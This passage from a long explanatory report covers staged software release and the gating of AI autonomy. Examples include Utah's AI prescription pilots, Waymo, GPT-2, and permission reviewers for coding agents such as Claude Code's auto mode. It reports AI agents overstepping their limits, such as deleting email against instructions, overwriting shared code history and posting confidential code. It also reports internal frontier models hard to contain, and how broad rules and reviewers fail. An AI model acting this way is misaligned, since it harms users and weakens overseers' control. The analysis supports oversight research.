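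Careful engineers compare the new version with the old one over the same hours, because a bank's outage or a big sale can raise failures in both. They also have to decide how long to run the new version before expanding it, because some faults take time to appear no matter how many customers use it. A program that slowly uses up a computer's memory may run well for three days and then crash. If bills go out on the 1st of the month, a test that runs from the 5th to the 20th will miss a billing error.

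Returning to the old version is usually easy for the shop, which keeps it running and redirects customers to it. It is harder when the failure also disables the means of going back. On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty update to its customers' Windows computers around the world without staging it, and about 8.5 million of them crashed. CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes, but computers that failed to start couldn't download a correction, so technicians had to repair many of them by hand. The company did stage new versions of its main program, but it had treated this update as data.

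### What Doctronic's AI may do

A lost order shows up in seconds and is easy to count, but a wrong prescription may do harm weeks later, and doctors may disagree about whether it was wrong. Utah has been trying staged release under these conditions since January 2026. State law lets Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy waive particular state rules for one company for a limited time, provided the agency that regulates the field also signs.

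The first medical agreement was with Doctronic, a company that runs a health chatbot. The parties signed the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* in October 2025, although it is still titled a draft. The agreement lets the company's AI renew a Utah resident's existing prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days. The AI may renew only the nearly 200 drugs on an attached list, and it may not renew controlled substances, start a new medicine or change a treatment plan.

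The patient first proves their identity and photographs the old label or bottle. The AI looks for a more recent prescription in a national pharmacy database, then asks about side effects, other medicines, allergies, recent illnesses and laboratory tests. If the answers conflict or the case is too complicated, it passes the patient to a doctor licensed in Utah. Patients and pharmacists can also ask for a doctor to take over.

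The signed agreement sets out three phases:

| Phase | Patients | What physicians review |
|---|---|---|
| One | The first 250 | Every renewal, before the pharmacy receives it |
| Two | The next 1,000 | Every decision, afterwards |
| Three | Everyone later | 5–10% of renewals each month |

Phase two is the biggest expansion, because from then on a patient could be taking the tablets before any doctor has looked at the renewal.

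### Patients or prescriptions

Axios' *Utah permits nation's first AI drug prescriptions* (2026) reported at the launch that physicians would review the first 250 prescriptions in each drug class, but the signed agreement set the threshold at 250 patients across all drugs. The state has since amended the rule, which is now close to what Axios reported. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, each group of medicines now advances to the next phase separately, once pharmacies have filled 250 prescriptions in that group and the office has approved the move.

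The sources also disagree about how much review phase two requires. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that the company will check 10% of cases in that phase, but the agreement requires physicians to review every decision for all 1,000 patients, and sampling starts only in phase three. The amendment the state describes changes the conditions for entering phase two but does not change the amount of review within it.

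The amendment fixed a weakness in the original rule, which could have allowed phase two to open for blood thinners after 250 patients who mostly took blood-pressure tablets. If only five of them had been taking blood thinners, even a perfect record would have been compatible with a 45% error rate on those drugs, as with the foreign refunds in the previous section.

Grouping doesn't completely solve the problem, because drugs in the same group can carry very different risks. The original list put flecainide, a heart-rhythm drug that can itself cause dangerous rhythms, in the same class as common blood-pressure tablets. The state later removed flecainide and the headache drug butalbital from the list.

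### The first five months

Doctronic's physicians reviewed every request in the first five months. Fierce Healthcare reports that the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases and passed the other 28% to a physician. The first reviewer agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals and asked for more information on the rest, which a second physician then reviewed. In 97% of cases, at least one of the two physicians found the renewal appropriate.

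The first physician would approve about 910 of 1,000 recommended renewals. The second would approve about 60 of the remaining 90, leaving about 30 that neither would approve. The sample was small, and the reviewers worked for the company whose product they were judging. The state has since begun an independent evaluation.

It is difficult to tell whether these results are good enough, because the agreement lists what the company must measure in phase one, including how often physicians agree with the AI, but gives no figure that the AI has to reach. People outside the office know when it may consider phase two, but they can't know what result would lead it to refuse.

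Utah's second agreement sets more definite requirements. It covers Legion Health's AI, which renews maintenance drugs for mental health, such as common antidepressants, and hands the patient to a clinician if it detects suicidal thoughts, mania, pregnancy or a severe side effect. According to the Utah Department of Commerce, physicians review the first 250 requests before the pharmacy receives anything, and their rate of agreement with the AI must exceed 98%. They review the next 1,000 afterwards, and the rate must exceed 99%.

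### What the agreement gates show

To pass Legion's first gate, the AI can have at most 4 disagreements in 250 requests, since 5 would make exactly 98%. The method used for the refunds also works when a few failures are allowed, and it gives these upper bounds on *p*, the true rate of disagreement:

| Gate | Most disagreements allowed | Rate in the sample | 95% upper bound on *p* |
|---|---|---|---|
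| Over 98% of 250 | 4 | 1.6% | 3.6% |
| Over 99% of 1,000 | 9 | 0.9% | 1.6% |

An AI that only just passes the first gate could have a true disagreement rate of about 3.6%, even though the gate appears to set a limit of 2%. An AI with a true rate of 3% still has a 13% chance of passing, while one with a true rate of 1% has an 11% chance of failing.

At the upper bound for the second gate, a physician would object to 160 of the next 10,000 renewals. The bound covers disagreements of every kind, so it doesn't measure how many of those objections would be serious. Most might concern a missing detail rather than a danger.

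By the third phase, reviewers see so few cases that a rare problem could go on for months. Suppose Doctronic's AI eventually renews 2,000 prescriptions a month, 4 of them dangerous, and physicians review 5% of the total. Each month, they have only about a 19% chance of seeing at least one of the dangerous renewals. The sample probably won't reveal the problem quickly, though complaints or pharmacists' questions may.

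None of the phases has a minimum length. The agreement measures them by number of patients, so a popular service could complete phase one in a few days, before anyone had finished a 30-day renewal. A drug that slowly damages a patient's kidneys would not have affected the agreement rate by then. The company has to report adverse outcomes only if it becomes aware of them.

### What counts as agreement

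Utah has published no agreement threshold for Doctronic, but Doctronic's results show how much a threshold would depend on the definition of agreement. The table compares these results with Legion's first gate and the 95% that Utah requires from Nolla Health, whose AI prescribes acne treatments.

| What counts as agreement | Doctronic's result | At least 95% | Over 98% |
|---|---|---|---|
| The first physician approves the recommended renewal | 91% | Fail | Fail |
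| At least one of two physicians approves it | 97% | Pass | Fail |
| The first physician supports the AI's decision, including decisions to escalate | About 85% | Fail | Fail |
| No objection carries more than a "minor-to-moderate" risk | 100% of cases reported in the first three months | Pass | Pass |

The third row includes the cases the AI escalated. Physicians considered 69% of the clinical escalations appropriate and the rest overly cautious. If all the escalations were clinical, the combined rate is 0.72 × 0.91 + 0.28 × 0.69, or about 85%. The last row uses the risk ratings in the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, a status update from about three months after launch.

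Sending a patient to a doctor unnecessarily wastes time but is rarely dangerous, so a safety gate could reasonably exclude such errors. Counting the more favourable of two opinions is harder to defend, because a second reviewer can then only raise the score. A fairer rule would also send some of the approved renewals to a second physician and count any new objections.

The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the Medical Licensing Board, reports that clinicians agree with the AI as often as they agree with each other. That is encouraging, but it also limits how useful an agreement gate can be. If two doctors disagree about 9% of renewals, a third doctor would also fail a gate that requires 98% agreement. A company could still pass the gate by handling easier cases, or by defining agreement loosely enough to allow for ordinary differences of opinion. Legion's narrow list of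 drugs may make 98% more realistic.

Physicians and the AI can also agree and both be wrong. The reviewers used the information the AI had gathered to judge whether each renewal was appropriate. If the AI never asked about a patient's fainting spells, the reviewer wouldn't know about them, and the case would count as an agreement. The American College of Physicians wrote to the Board's chair that agreement rates alone do not establish that the tool is safe for independent use.

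The system may also change between phases. Adam Oskowitz, one of Doctronic's founders, told Fierce Healthcare that the company can "tune the system" to approve more renewals, since physicians thought many of the escalations were unnecessary. That could help patients, but the 91% doesn't cover the borderline cases the system would start to approve. Physicians would need to measure agreement again on the tuned version to justify phase two.

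### The Medical Licensing Board's objection

On 20 April 2026 the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) asked the state to suspend the pilot immediately. The Board had learned of the agreement only after the system was live. In its letter, the Board argues that a refill is a clinical decision, in which a doctor adjusts the dose, looks for side effects and new interactions, and checks that the drug still works. Without that assessment, patients may stay on outdated treatment for months or years.

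The state refused the next day. The Utah Division of Professional Licensing's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) explains that a physician was reviewing every renewal before the pharmacy received it, so the program already met the normal standard of care. It adds that medical professionals had vetted the plan before launch and that the state could change or cancel the pilot if it missed its safety benchmarks.

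This is a good answer to the demand for immediate suspension, because the AI has been trusted with very little while doctors approve everything. It is less convincing on the Board's main worry, which is about the later phases, when this reason for refusing to suspend will no longer apply. The strength of the gate before phase two therefore matters more than anything that happens in phase one, but it has no published pass mark.

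The agreement rate would not capture some of the possible harm. Stanford Law School's *Utah’s Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026) notes that doctors use an expiring prescription to bring patients in and check on other problems. If a patient's blood-pressure renewal is correct but she skips the visit at which her doctor would have found a lump, the reviewers will still record an agreement. To measure this harm, the state would have to compare the later health of patients who use the service with that of similar patients who don't.

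The same article criticised the limited pre-launch evidence. Doctronic's proposal cites a study of 500 urgent-care consultations in which the AI's treatment plan matched the clinician's in 99.2% of cases. Urgent care mostly involves new complaints, whereas a renewal requires the AI to notice when a long-standing treatment is no longer suitable. The first real evidence on renewals came from the first 250 patients.

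Because the Board complained, it now has a working group that discusses proposals with the state before approval, and outside evaluators are checking the data Doctronic reports.

In July 2026 Doctronic expected to move soon to fully automated refills, according to ABC News' *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions* (2026). The pilot was still in phase one when Fierce Healthcare described it seven months into the program. The state's FAQ, which covers pilots from as late as October, mentions no approval for phase two. Doctronic's one-year term was due to end that month, and the office would have to decide whether to extend it.

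### From refills to first prescriptions

Utah widened the program anyway, and by October 2026 it had approved three more pilots, all of which could eventually run without a human reviewing each decision (Vaidya, 2026, *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women's health*). One of them lets Nolla Health's AI diagnose mild acne in adults and issue a first prescription for a cream or gel. This is a new kind of action because the AI chooses a treatment that no doctor has already chosen for that patient.

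Accounts of Nolla's stages differ:

| Stage | ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) | The state's FAQ |
|---|---|---|
| One | 100 patients; one physician approves each prescription | Two independent physicians approve each prescription |
| Two | 500 patients; physicians review daily, afterwards | Physicians review weekly, afterwards |
| Three | Physicians review a sample weekly | Physicians review at least 10% monthly, and every reported harm or disagreement |

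According to the FAQ, the system moves from the first stage to the second only if physicians agree with the AI at least 95% of the time and the AI misses no "hard stop", such as pregnancy or severe acne, across hundreds of cases. It is unclear how a first stage of 100 patients would supply hundreds of cases.

If the gate did rest on 100 cases, it would allow 5 disagreements, so the true disagreement rate could be as high as about 10%. There would be even less evidence on hard stops, because only patients who should trigger one can test them. If 10 of the 100 were such patients and the AI caught them all, it could still miss up to 26% of such patients in general.

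Nolla's 95% threshold is lower than Legion's, even though the state says that starting a treatment carries more clinical responsibility than renewing one. The lower threshold may be justified because a poor choice of cream will usually cause irritation rather than lasting damage, and the AI can only select from treatments approved in advance. But Nolla reports that clinicians agreed with more than 96% of its recommendations before the pilot, so if the pilot's patients resemble the earlier ones, meeting the threshold will mostly confirm what the company already believes.

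The agreement is clearer about returning to an earlier stage. After a critical failure, a data breach or a severe adverse event, the company must tell the state within 24 hours and return to full human review. This protects later patients quickly if someone recognises the event and connects it to the AI.

The success or failure of Doctronic's pilot is little evidence about Nolla's, which involves a different company, system and task. However, the state can apply its experience of supervising such pilots, including the need to involve the Board early and to set a numerical threshold for passing the gate.

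### Waymo's robotaxis

Robotaxi companies have been releasing systems in stages for longer, and their failures are easier to count. Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, began carrying members of the public around the suburbs of Phoenix in 2017 with an employee at the wheel. In October 2020 it opened driverless rides to everyone there. The area was a relatively easy place to start because it has wide roads and little rain.

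In San Francisco, which has steep hills, fog and far more pedestrians, Waymo went back to an earlier stage. Selected passengers rode with an employee at the wheel from 2021. Waymo's staff took driverless rides from 2022, the company began charging for driverless rides in August 2023, and anyone could book one from June 2024. Waymo followed a similar order for freeways. Employees began taking driverless freeway rides in Phoenix in January 2024, and the public could take them from November 2025.

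Waymo used its Phoenix record to justify entering San Francisco, but still went through the early stages there. Its competitor Cruise expanded quickly in the same city and lost its California driverless permits in October 2023.

Waymo also has a gate for each new version of its software. In "Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk" (2025), Francesca Favarò and colleagues at the company describe twelve criteria for approving a release. They include the predicted risk of collisions, performance in simulated emergencies, compliance with traffic rules and behaviour around pedestrians and cyclists. Using several criteria prevents a good average from hiding one serious weakness. However, Waymo does not publish the scores a release must reach, so outsiders can check what kinds of evidence it uses but not how strict the gate is.

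Self-driving car companies can check their results on the road. By the end of September 2025, Waymo's cars had driven 127 million miles without a human driver. The company calculated that they had been in 91% fewer crashes causing serious injury than human drivers would have been over the same distance in the same areas. This is much stronger evidence than an agreement rate, because it measures the harm itself and compares it with what would probably have happened otherwise.

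The record does not yet meet RAND's calculated threshold of 275 million miles without a death. In January 2025, a speeding car in San Francisco hit a line of stopped vehicles, including an empty Waymo, and a person in another vehicle died. The record includes this fatal crash if it counts every crash involving a Waymo, but not if it counts only those a Waymo caused. Counting every crash is safer for comparisons because nobody has to argue about blame, but it is a weaker measure of the software's own mistakes.

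The comparison also left out freeways, so Waymo had to base its case for opening them to the public on employees' rides, tests and simulation rather than the 127 million miles. This step changed the driving conditions and also increased the potential harm, since a crash at 65 miles per hour is much more likely to kill someone than one at 25.

Crash statistics can miss dangerous behaviour that has not yet hurt anyone. In autumn 2025, the school district in Austin, Texas, recorded about 20 times when Waymo cars illegally passed a school bus that had stopped for children. Waymo recalled its software in December. Nobody had been injured, so the passes did not appear as crashes, but each could have killed a child. A rule fixed beforehand, such as counting any pass of a stopped school bus as a failure, would have caught the first one.

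### GPT-2 and the problem of going back

In February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). OpenAI feared that people would use the full model to mass-produce fake news and spam, so it withheld that model and published a version less than a tenth as large. It published a larger version in May, a still larger one in August, and the full model in November. By then, it had found no strong evidence of misuse.

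This looked like a canary release but lacked two of its parts. OpenAI had not announced what finding would make it withhold the next version. It also had no way to undo a release, because anyone can copy a published model and the developer can't recall the copies. The delay did give researchers nine months to study how convincing the model's text was and how to detect it. But others could build similar models in the meantime, and in August two computer science graduates published their own version of the full-sized GPT-2, trained with about $50,000 worth of computing.

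Companies that run a model on their own computers can still withdraw it after release, limit who uses it and watch for misuse. This makes staging more useful, but a small group of users is a poor test for rare and deliberate harm. Suppose one user in a million would try to use a new model for a serious cyberattack. A limited release to 10,000 people has only about a 1% chance of including such a user, and even less if the company invites people it already trusts. A first month without an attack is therefore very weak evidence of what would happen with a hundred million users.

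For this kind of harm, developers have to hire testers to attempt the attack before release and measure how much the model helps. The limited stage is still valuable if it gives defenders time to repair the weaknesses that the model can find, but a clean record during that stage is weak evidence that a wider release would be safe.

### Government access before release

In 2026 the US government became involved in staged releases. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) describes a June executive order that called for a voluntary framework giving the government access to leading models up to 30 days before release. The order disclaims any licensing requirement. Yet on 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. OpenAI initially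 limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare calls the result a licensing system in practice.

These events show that an outside authority can now delay or reverse a release, which nobody could have done with GPT-2, but they don't show that there is a gate. The Information reported in November that the administration was refusing to release information about the testing framework. Without a published standard, a company can't prepare for the test, and the public can't tell whether a model passed because it was safe or because the government had other reasons to let it through. Secrecy has some justification, since a detailed list of dangerous tests could help attackers. The government could still do what Utah does for an acne cream and publish who decides, what kinds of result stop a release, and how a company gets a model back into use.

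Thirty days is also a short wait. It may be enough for experts to find out whether a model can break into a well-defended network, but it can't reveal effects that take many users or many months to appear, such as slow changes in how people rely on the model. Those would have to be measured after release.

### Whether internal use is a safe stage

A developer's own staff use the model before any of these stages. On 24 November 2026 Axios reported that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their strongest internal models could be released safely. These models were far more powerful than the companies' public ones and had been hard to contain or control in internal tests. Some insiders thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted training to stop. Staff were also debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only.

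There is a reasonable case for starting with internal use, which is the smallest possible stage by number of users. The company knows the employees using the model, no stranger can ask it for help with an attack, and the developer can watch every session and switch the model off.

In response to Axios, Anthropic said that keeping a model internal does not make it safe, and that the company might slow down or hold models back. A release stage determines what a model can do as well as how many people can use it. An internal model may be able to edit the company's code, run experiments on its computers and help train its successor, none of which a customer's chatbot can do. Keeping a model internal removes most of the risk if the main danger is that people will misuse it. But if the danger is that the model will act against instructions, internal use may give it access to the most valuable systems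 first, with the least outside scrutiny.

A company that keeps a model for internal use could also avoid the government's check, because the framework gives officials access only before a release. The company could address this by treating internal use as an expansion step with its own gate. It would start the model in a sealed test environment and grant access to code, credentials and training runs one at a time. OpenAI told Axios that new safety requirements could slow its releases, but delaying a public release does not by itself limit what the model may do inside the company.

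## Deciding which actions a software agent may take without asking

A software agent's permission rules determine whether each command, file change or message goes ahead at once or waits for approval. Users and developers change these rules to let the agent take more actions without asking.

### Allow, ask and deny

Most systems give each rule one of three outcomes. An allow rule lets the agent take matching actions without asking, an ask rule makes it wait for a person's approval, and a deny rule blocks the action. A cautious system applies the strictest rule when several match and asks a person when none match.

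Software that the agent can't change has to enforce the rules. Instructions to the model are less reliable. In February 2026, an agent began deleting a researcher's email even though she had told it to confirm before acting.

Rules also differ in what they refer to:

| The rule refers to | Example for the office assistant | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| A tool | Allow the email program | It sends any file to anybody |
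| An argument (a detail the agent fills in) | Allow email to addresses inside the company | It sends a salary to the wrong colleague |
| A resource | Allow reading in the shared folder | Someone saves a private file there |
| A consequence | Ask before spending money | The software doesn't recognise a purchase as spending |

Rules about consequences are the easiest to understand, because "ask before deleting anything" covers every tool that can delete. But the software must then identify those tools. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) used a language model to identify the kinds of action each tool could take from its name and description. The model chose exactly the right set for 69 of 100 tools that Yan had not used to refine the instructions. In simulations, rules that forbade one kind of action failed to stop 14% of the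 tools they should have blocked. Sending uncertain cases to the user reduced this only to 11%, because the model was confident about most of its mistakes. It also classified each tool rather than each use, so it could not have distinguished a €5 purchase from a €5,000 one.

In *How Agents Ask for Permission*, Michael and Roesner (2026) reviewed 21 proposed systems that let individual users set permissions. Some offer a fixed choice such as "always", "once" or "never", while one lets users write their own rules as programs. The proposals aim for little work for the user, precisely defined rules, and enforcement that doesn't depend on an AI's judgement, but none fully achieves all three. The five commercial agents that Michael and Roesner tried tended either to interrupt the user constantly or to leave decisions to an automated reviewer that the user could hardly inspect or adjust.

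### How one broad rule undoes the rest

Suppose a programmer has a rule that denies `rm`, the command that deletes files. To avoid approving each Python script, she also allows any command that begins with `python`. A Python script can delete files, read passwords and send data over the internet. If the agent writes such a script and runs `python cleanup.py`, the rule against `rm` does not block it, because the command does not match the rule. Unless a sandbox limits the agent, it can now do, without asking, almost everything that her own account can do.

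According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule by June 2026 that let the agent run some shell commands without asking. The company reports that 5% allowed every shell command and another 43% allowed an interpreter such as Python, which is nearly as permissive. A quarter of interactive sessions began in a mode that skips all permission checks.

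A rule like this often starts from reasonable experience. The programmer may have approved 50 harmless scripts in a row. But those scripts ran tests or reformatted data, and the rule covers any script the agent might write. A narrower rule, such as allowing one named test script, would match her evidence much better, provided the agent can't rewrite that script.

### Claude Code's three tiers

Claude Code has several permission modes. In manual mode it asks before running commands or changing files, and in bypass mode it doesn't ask at all. Auto mode lies between them. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes how it sorts actions into three tiers:

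| Tier | Actions | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Reading and searching files, and anything that the user's narrow allow rules cover | The action runs at once |
| 2 | Writing and editing files inside the project folder | The action runs at once, and the user can review it through version control |
| 3 | Shell commands, web requests, outside tools, starting other agents, and changes outside the project | An automated reviewer decides |

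The first two tiers rest on the familiar reasons that reading changes nothing and edits are reversible. The third tier covers some of the gaps in this reasoning, because leaking data or running a harmful script normally requires a web request or a shell command. Anthropic instructs the reviewer to judge a script by what it does rather than by its name.

When a user switches to auto mode, Claude Code suspends allow rules that are broad enough to permit arbitrary programs, including the rule for Python, because they would let the most dangerous commands bypass the reviewer. Anthropic acknowledges that its list of such rules will always be incomplete.

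The reviewer is a language model that receives the user's messages and the agent's actions. It doesn't receive the agent's explanations, so the agent can't use them to persuade it to make a bad decision. It also doesn't receive the contents of files or web pages, since an attacker could hide instructions there. A quick filter checks every action in the third tier and errs on the side of blocking. If the filter flags an action, the reviewer reconsiders it at length.

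By default, the reviewer has more than twenty rules about what to block. They cover destroying data, sending it outside, switching off logging, and interfering with other people's work. When the reviewer blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer way to do the task. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code falls back to asking the user. If nobody is there to ask, it stops.

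In August 2026 Anthropic made auto mode the default for new sessions on its individual and team plans. The *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) says that auto mode has been the built-in starting mode on every plan since version 2.1.283. If a downloaded project's settings specify bypass mode, Claude Code starts in manual mode instead. Without this protection, an attacker could widen the agent's permissions just by publishing a project.

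Changing the default expanded the agent's permissions for every user who had never chosen a mode. Anthropic supported the change with several months of tests, but didn't specify in the announcement any result that would have stopped it.

### What the reviewer misses

Anthropic tested an earlier version of the reviewer on three sets of actions:

| Test | Quick filter alone | Whole reviewer |
|---|---|---|
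| Harmless actions blocked, out of 10,000 real ones | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Overreaching actions missed, out of 52 real ones | 6.6% | 17% |
| Data leaks missed, out of 1,000 artificial ones | 1.8% | 5.7% |

Of every 10,000 harmless actions, the slower stage allows about 810 that would otherwise be stopped, but it also lets through more dangerous actions. Without it, the agent would stop unnecessarily about once in every twelve actions, and many users would probably go back to bypass mode.

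The 17% miss rate is the most relevant figure for overreach but also the least certain. Nine misses in 52 actions are compatible with a true rate as high as 28%. An employee refused each of the 52 actions or somebody flagged it later, so the set may leave out overreach that nobody noticed.

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer had identified the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said as permission. For example, a user asks the agent to "clean up the PR" (a proposed set of code changes), and the agent overwrites the shared history of the code. The request is related to the action but doesn't authorise it. Anthropic tried to fix this by rewording the reviewer's instructions, but found no version whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

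Judging whether an action is harmful is a different task from judging whether the user authorised it, and some models are much worse at the latter. *Same Operation, Different Permission* (2026) compares three reviewer models on 1,215 requests, of which the stated policy permits 767 and forbids 448:

| Reviewer | Correct | Permitted requests blocked | Forbidden requests allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
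| Qwen3.5-27B | 99.1% | 10 | 1 |
| Safeguard | 84.2% | 174 | About 18 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 69.4% | About 111 | 261 |

Requiring both Qwen3.5-27B and Safeguard to approve each request could prevent at most one more wrong approval than using Qwen3.5-27B alone, and the pair would block at least 174 permitted requests. That many needless refusals would give users a strong reason to switch the reviewers off.

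The 99.1% figure also applies to requests that can be compared against a written policy, and a user who types "clean up the PR" has not written one.

### Running the command before approving it

Sometimes no reviewer can tell from a command what it will do. Programmers use `make clean && make` to delete the files from a previous build and then build the project again, but a separate file in the project determines what `clean` deletes. In *Shall We Approve?*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) give an example of an agent proposing this command in two projects. In one, the command deletes a folder of generated files, and in the other it deletes the source code and its saved history.

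The Caper system runs a command before deciding whether to approve it. It takes a snapshot of the sandbox, cuts off the network and executes the command while recording which files it changes, which passwords it reads and which connections it attempts. A language model then compares a short report of these effects with the user's request. If the model approves, Caper keeps the changes. Otherwise, it restores the snapshot and tells the agent why.

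Wu and colleagues compared Caper with six existing systems. On 682 coding tasks with a hidden danger, harm occurred in 6.7% with Caper and in 14.8% to 21.2% with the others. On 102 tasks where the danger was inside a tool that the command started, the rates were 7.8% with Caper and 35.3% to 94.1% with the others. Caper also blocked about one of 102 harmless tasks that used identical commands.

One of the six was Claude Code's auto mode, but with another company's model as the reviewer, so the results don't measure the product Anthropic sells. Wu and colleagues also built the hidden-danger test themselves, around the weakness that Caper addresses. Still, a reviewer that reads only the command cannot tell the paired tasks apart, however capable it is.

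The method works only for effects that stay inside the sandbox, so Caper is most useful for coding, where many mistakes were already reversible, and least useful for payments and messages. A script can also run harmlessly at first and cause damage later.

Anthropic now gives its own reviewer some information about the effects of the agent's actions. Before the agent discards unsaved changes to code, the reviewer receives a list of those changes. It also checks whether the destination of an upload is public or private.

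### How users widen permissions

Reviewers matter because people gradually stop reviewing each action themselves. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), the Anthropic study that Digital Watch reported on, covers the use of Claude Code before auto mode became the default. People with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any manual approval in roughly 20% of sessions, and by 750 sessions the figure was over 40%.

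Interruptions also rose, from 5% of turns among people with about ten sessions to around 9% among experienced users. (A turn is the work between the user's message and the agent's next stop.) Anthropic interprets the rise as experienced users switching from approving each step to intervening when something goes wrong.

That is plausible, but users' reasons for interrupting don't show that they were catching dangerous actions. The most common reason was to supply missing information or a correction (32%), and the next was that the agent was slow or doing too much (17%). Users can also interrupt only what they notice, and the agent may have already deleted a folder by then.

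The study can't fully separate the effect of experience from differences between users, since people who reach 750 sessions may have been more willing to trust the agent from the beginning. Some of the increase may also come from users changing a setting they never liked, because Claude Code asked about everything by default.

Companies are widening permissions too. In a survey that Zorz (2026) describes in *AI agent permissions are outrunning security*, 1,100 people responsible for decisions about IT or security answered questions about their AI systems. Seven in ten reported that AI could now act alone in cases where a person would have had to approve the action a year before, but only 49% could audit everything an agent did.

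### People compared with an automated reviewer

Anthropic concedes that replacing people who read each request carefully with a reviewer that misses 17% of overreach could make oversight worse. Users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts, but that doesn't prove they are careless, because most prompts are probably harmless. A better test is to plant some bad requests and see how many users approve, as a company can do with refund requests.

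Anthropic tested how well people catch dangerous commands in permission prompts, using 1,053 paid professional testers who worked on coding tasks in a test environment. Once per session, it replaced the text of a permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused the command in 143 cases (13.6%). Auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands (89%).

Auto mode blocked 800 dangerous commands that the testers approved, and the testers refused only 6 that auto mode allowed. Using both would have caught 943, or 89.6%, so human approval added almost nothing here. The testers also refused fewer dangerous commands as a session went on, from about 17% early in the session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, a decline researchers call approval fatigue.

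Anthropic was testing its own product and had a commercial interest in the result. The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had nothing to lose from a careless approval. A developer who could lose a month of work might read more carefully before approving an action.

Data from real use supports the same conclusion, but less strongly. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a severe harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. A model graded the harm, and users chose their own modes, so they may have used manual approval for riskier work.

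Yan seems to reach the opposite result in a study of 113 people who don't work in software. Each supervised a simulated assistant through a day of email, travel and shopping. The assistant proposed 18 actions, 7 of which went beyond its task, such as buying a lounge pass or reading private messages. Participants either approved every action themselves, used an automated reviewer that passed doubtful actions to them, or set four rules in advance:

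| Method | Overreach blocked | Average number of requests to the user |
|---|---|---|
| The user approves each action | 59.6% | 18.0 |
| An automated reviewer passes on doubtful actions | 53.9% | 10.0 |
| The user writes standing rules | 39.6% | 10.9 |

Several differences could explain why human approval did so much better here than in Anthropic's test:

| | Anthropic | Yan |
|---|---|---|
| Bad requests | One per session | 7 out of 18 |
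| Length | More than 50 requests in some sessions | 18 requests |
| Wording | Computer commands | Plain descriptions of the effect |
| Participants | Professional testers | People outside the software industry |
| After the reviewer objects | The action doesn't run | The participant decides |

People have more reason to keep reading when every second or third prompt contains a questionable request than when they have just approved 40 harmless ones. Plain wording probably also helped, since "post publicly that you are travelling" needs no interpretation. Session length can't be the main explanation, because Anthropic's testers caught only 17% even near the start. Neither study varied the other factors separately, so nobody knows how much each contributed.

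The last row of the table shows that the findings conflict less than they appear to. Yan's automated reviewer had flagged all seven overreaching actions, and the participants then approved 46% of them. Blocking everything it flagged would have stopped all seven, along with three actions that the task required. The automated reviewer therefore detected more than the people did in both studies, although seven actions are too few to estimate how often it would fail.

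Some of those approvals may also have been sensible. Yan counts an action as overreach if the assigned task didn't call for it, but a traveller who is offered insurance for $12 may want it. Almost everybody let the assistant call the airport to confirm the flight. Wanting the extra action doesn't explain why Anthropic's testers approved a clearly dangerous command.

### Why users' own rules blocked less

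Standing rules should avoid approval fatigue, because the user decides once, in advance, with time to think, but most of the rules in Yan's study still required the agent to ask. Each participant chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for four kinds of consequence: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something, and reading private information. Of the 140 rules, 114 were "ask".

So the participants who had written rules still had to make most decisions during the day, and they approved 67% of the overreaching actions they were asked about, compared with 40% among participants who were asked about every action. Of the 148 overreaching actions that went ahead, a person had approved 133, and only 15 ran automatically under an "allow" rule.

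Yan can't say why these participants approved more. They may have felt the rules had already dealt with anything serious. They also saw only the actions their own rules sent them, so the groups weren't judging quite the same requests. After correction for multiple comparisons, only the gap between standing rules and case-by-case approval remains statistically reliable. Yan also added participants to the rules group after random assignment had ended, though the original sample gives a similar result.

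Broad categories make "ask" an understandable choice. "Never spend money" would have stopped the airport taxi that the task required, while "always allow spending" would have let the agent buy an unneeded lounge pass. However, all the requests for private information were overreach, so "never" would have stopped them without blocking anything the task required. Only 10 of the 35 people, who didn't know in advance what would come up that day, chose "never" for this category.

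A system could instead learn a user's preferences from earlier decisions. In *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) used answers from 205 people to predict whether a person would let an agent share particular data. The predictions were right 85.1% of the time, or 94.4% counting only those the system was confident in. But the participants often granted too much or too little access, and a system that predicted their choices perfectly would repeat those mistakes.

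Yan suggests a compromise that would expand the agent's permissions one recipient at a time. After the user approves several messages to the same person, the system could propose a rule allowing messages to that person without asking, and let the user confirm it. Messages to new recipients would still require approval.

### How often agents overreach

How much this matters depends on how often agents attempt something they shouldn't. *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) collects 44 real cases of overreach and develops them into AuthorizationBench, a test of 286 tasks. In one task, a user asks the agent to diagnose a programming error and consult a forum. The agent finds the answer but also posts the user's confidential code on the forum. The sandbox deliberately doesn't prevent this, so the test measures what the agent does when only the user's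 instructions limit it.

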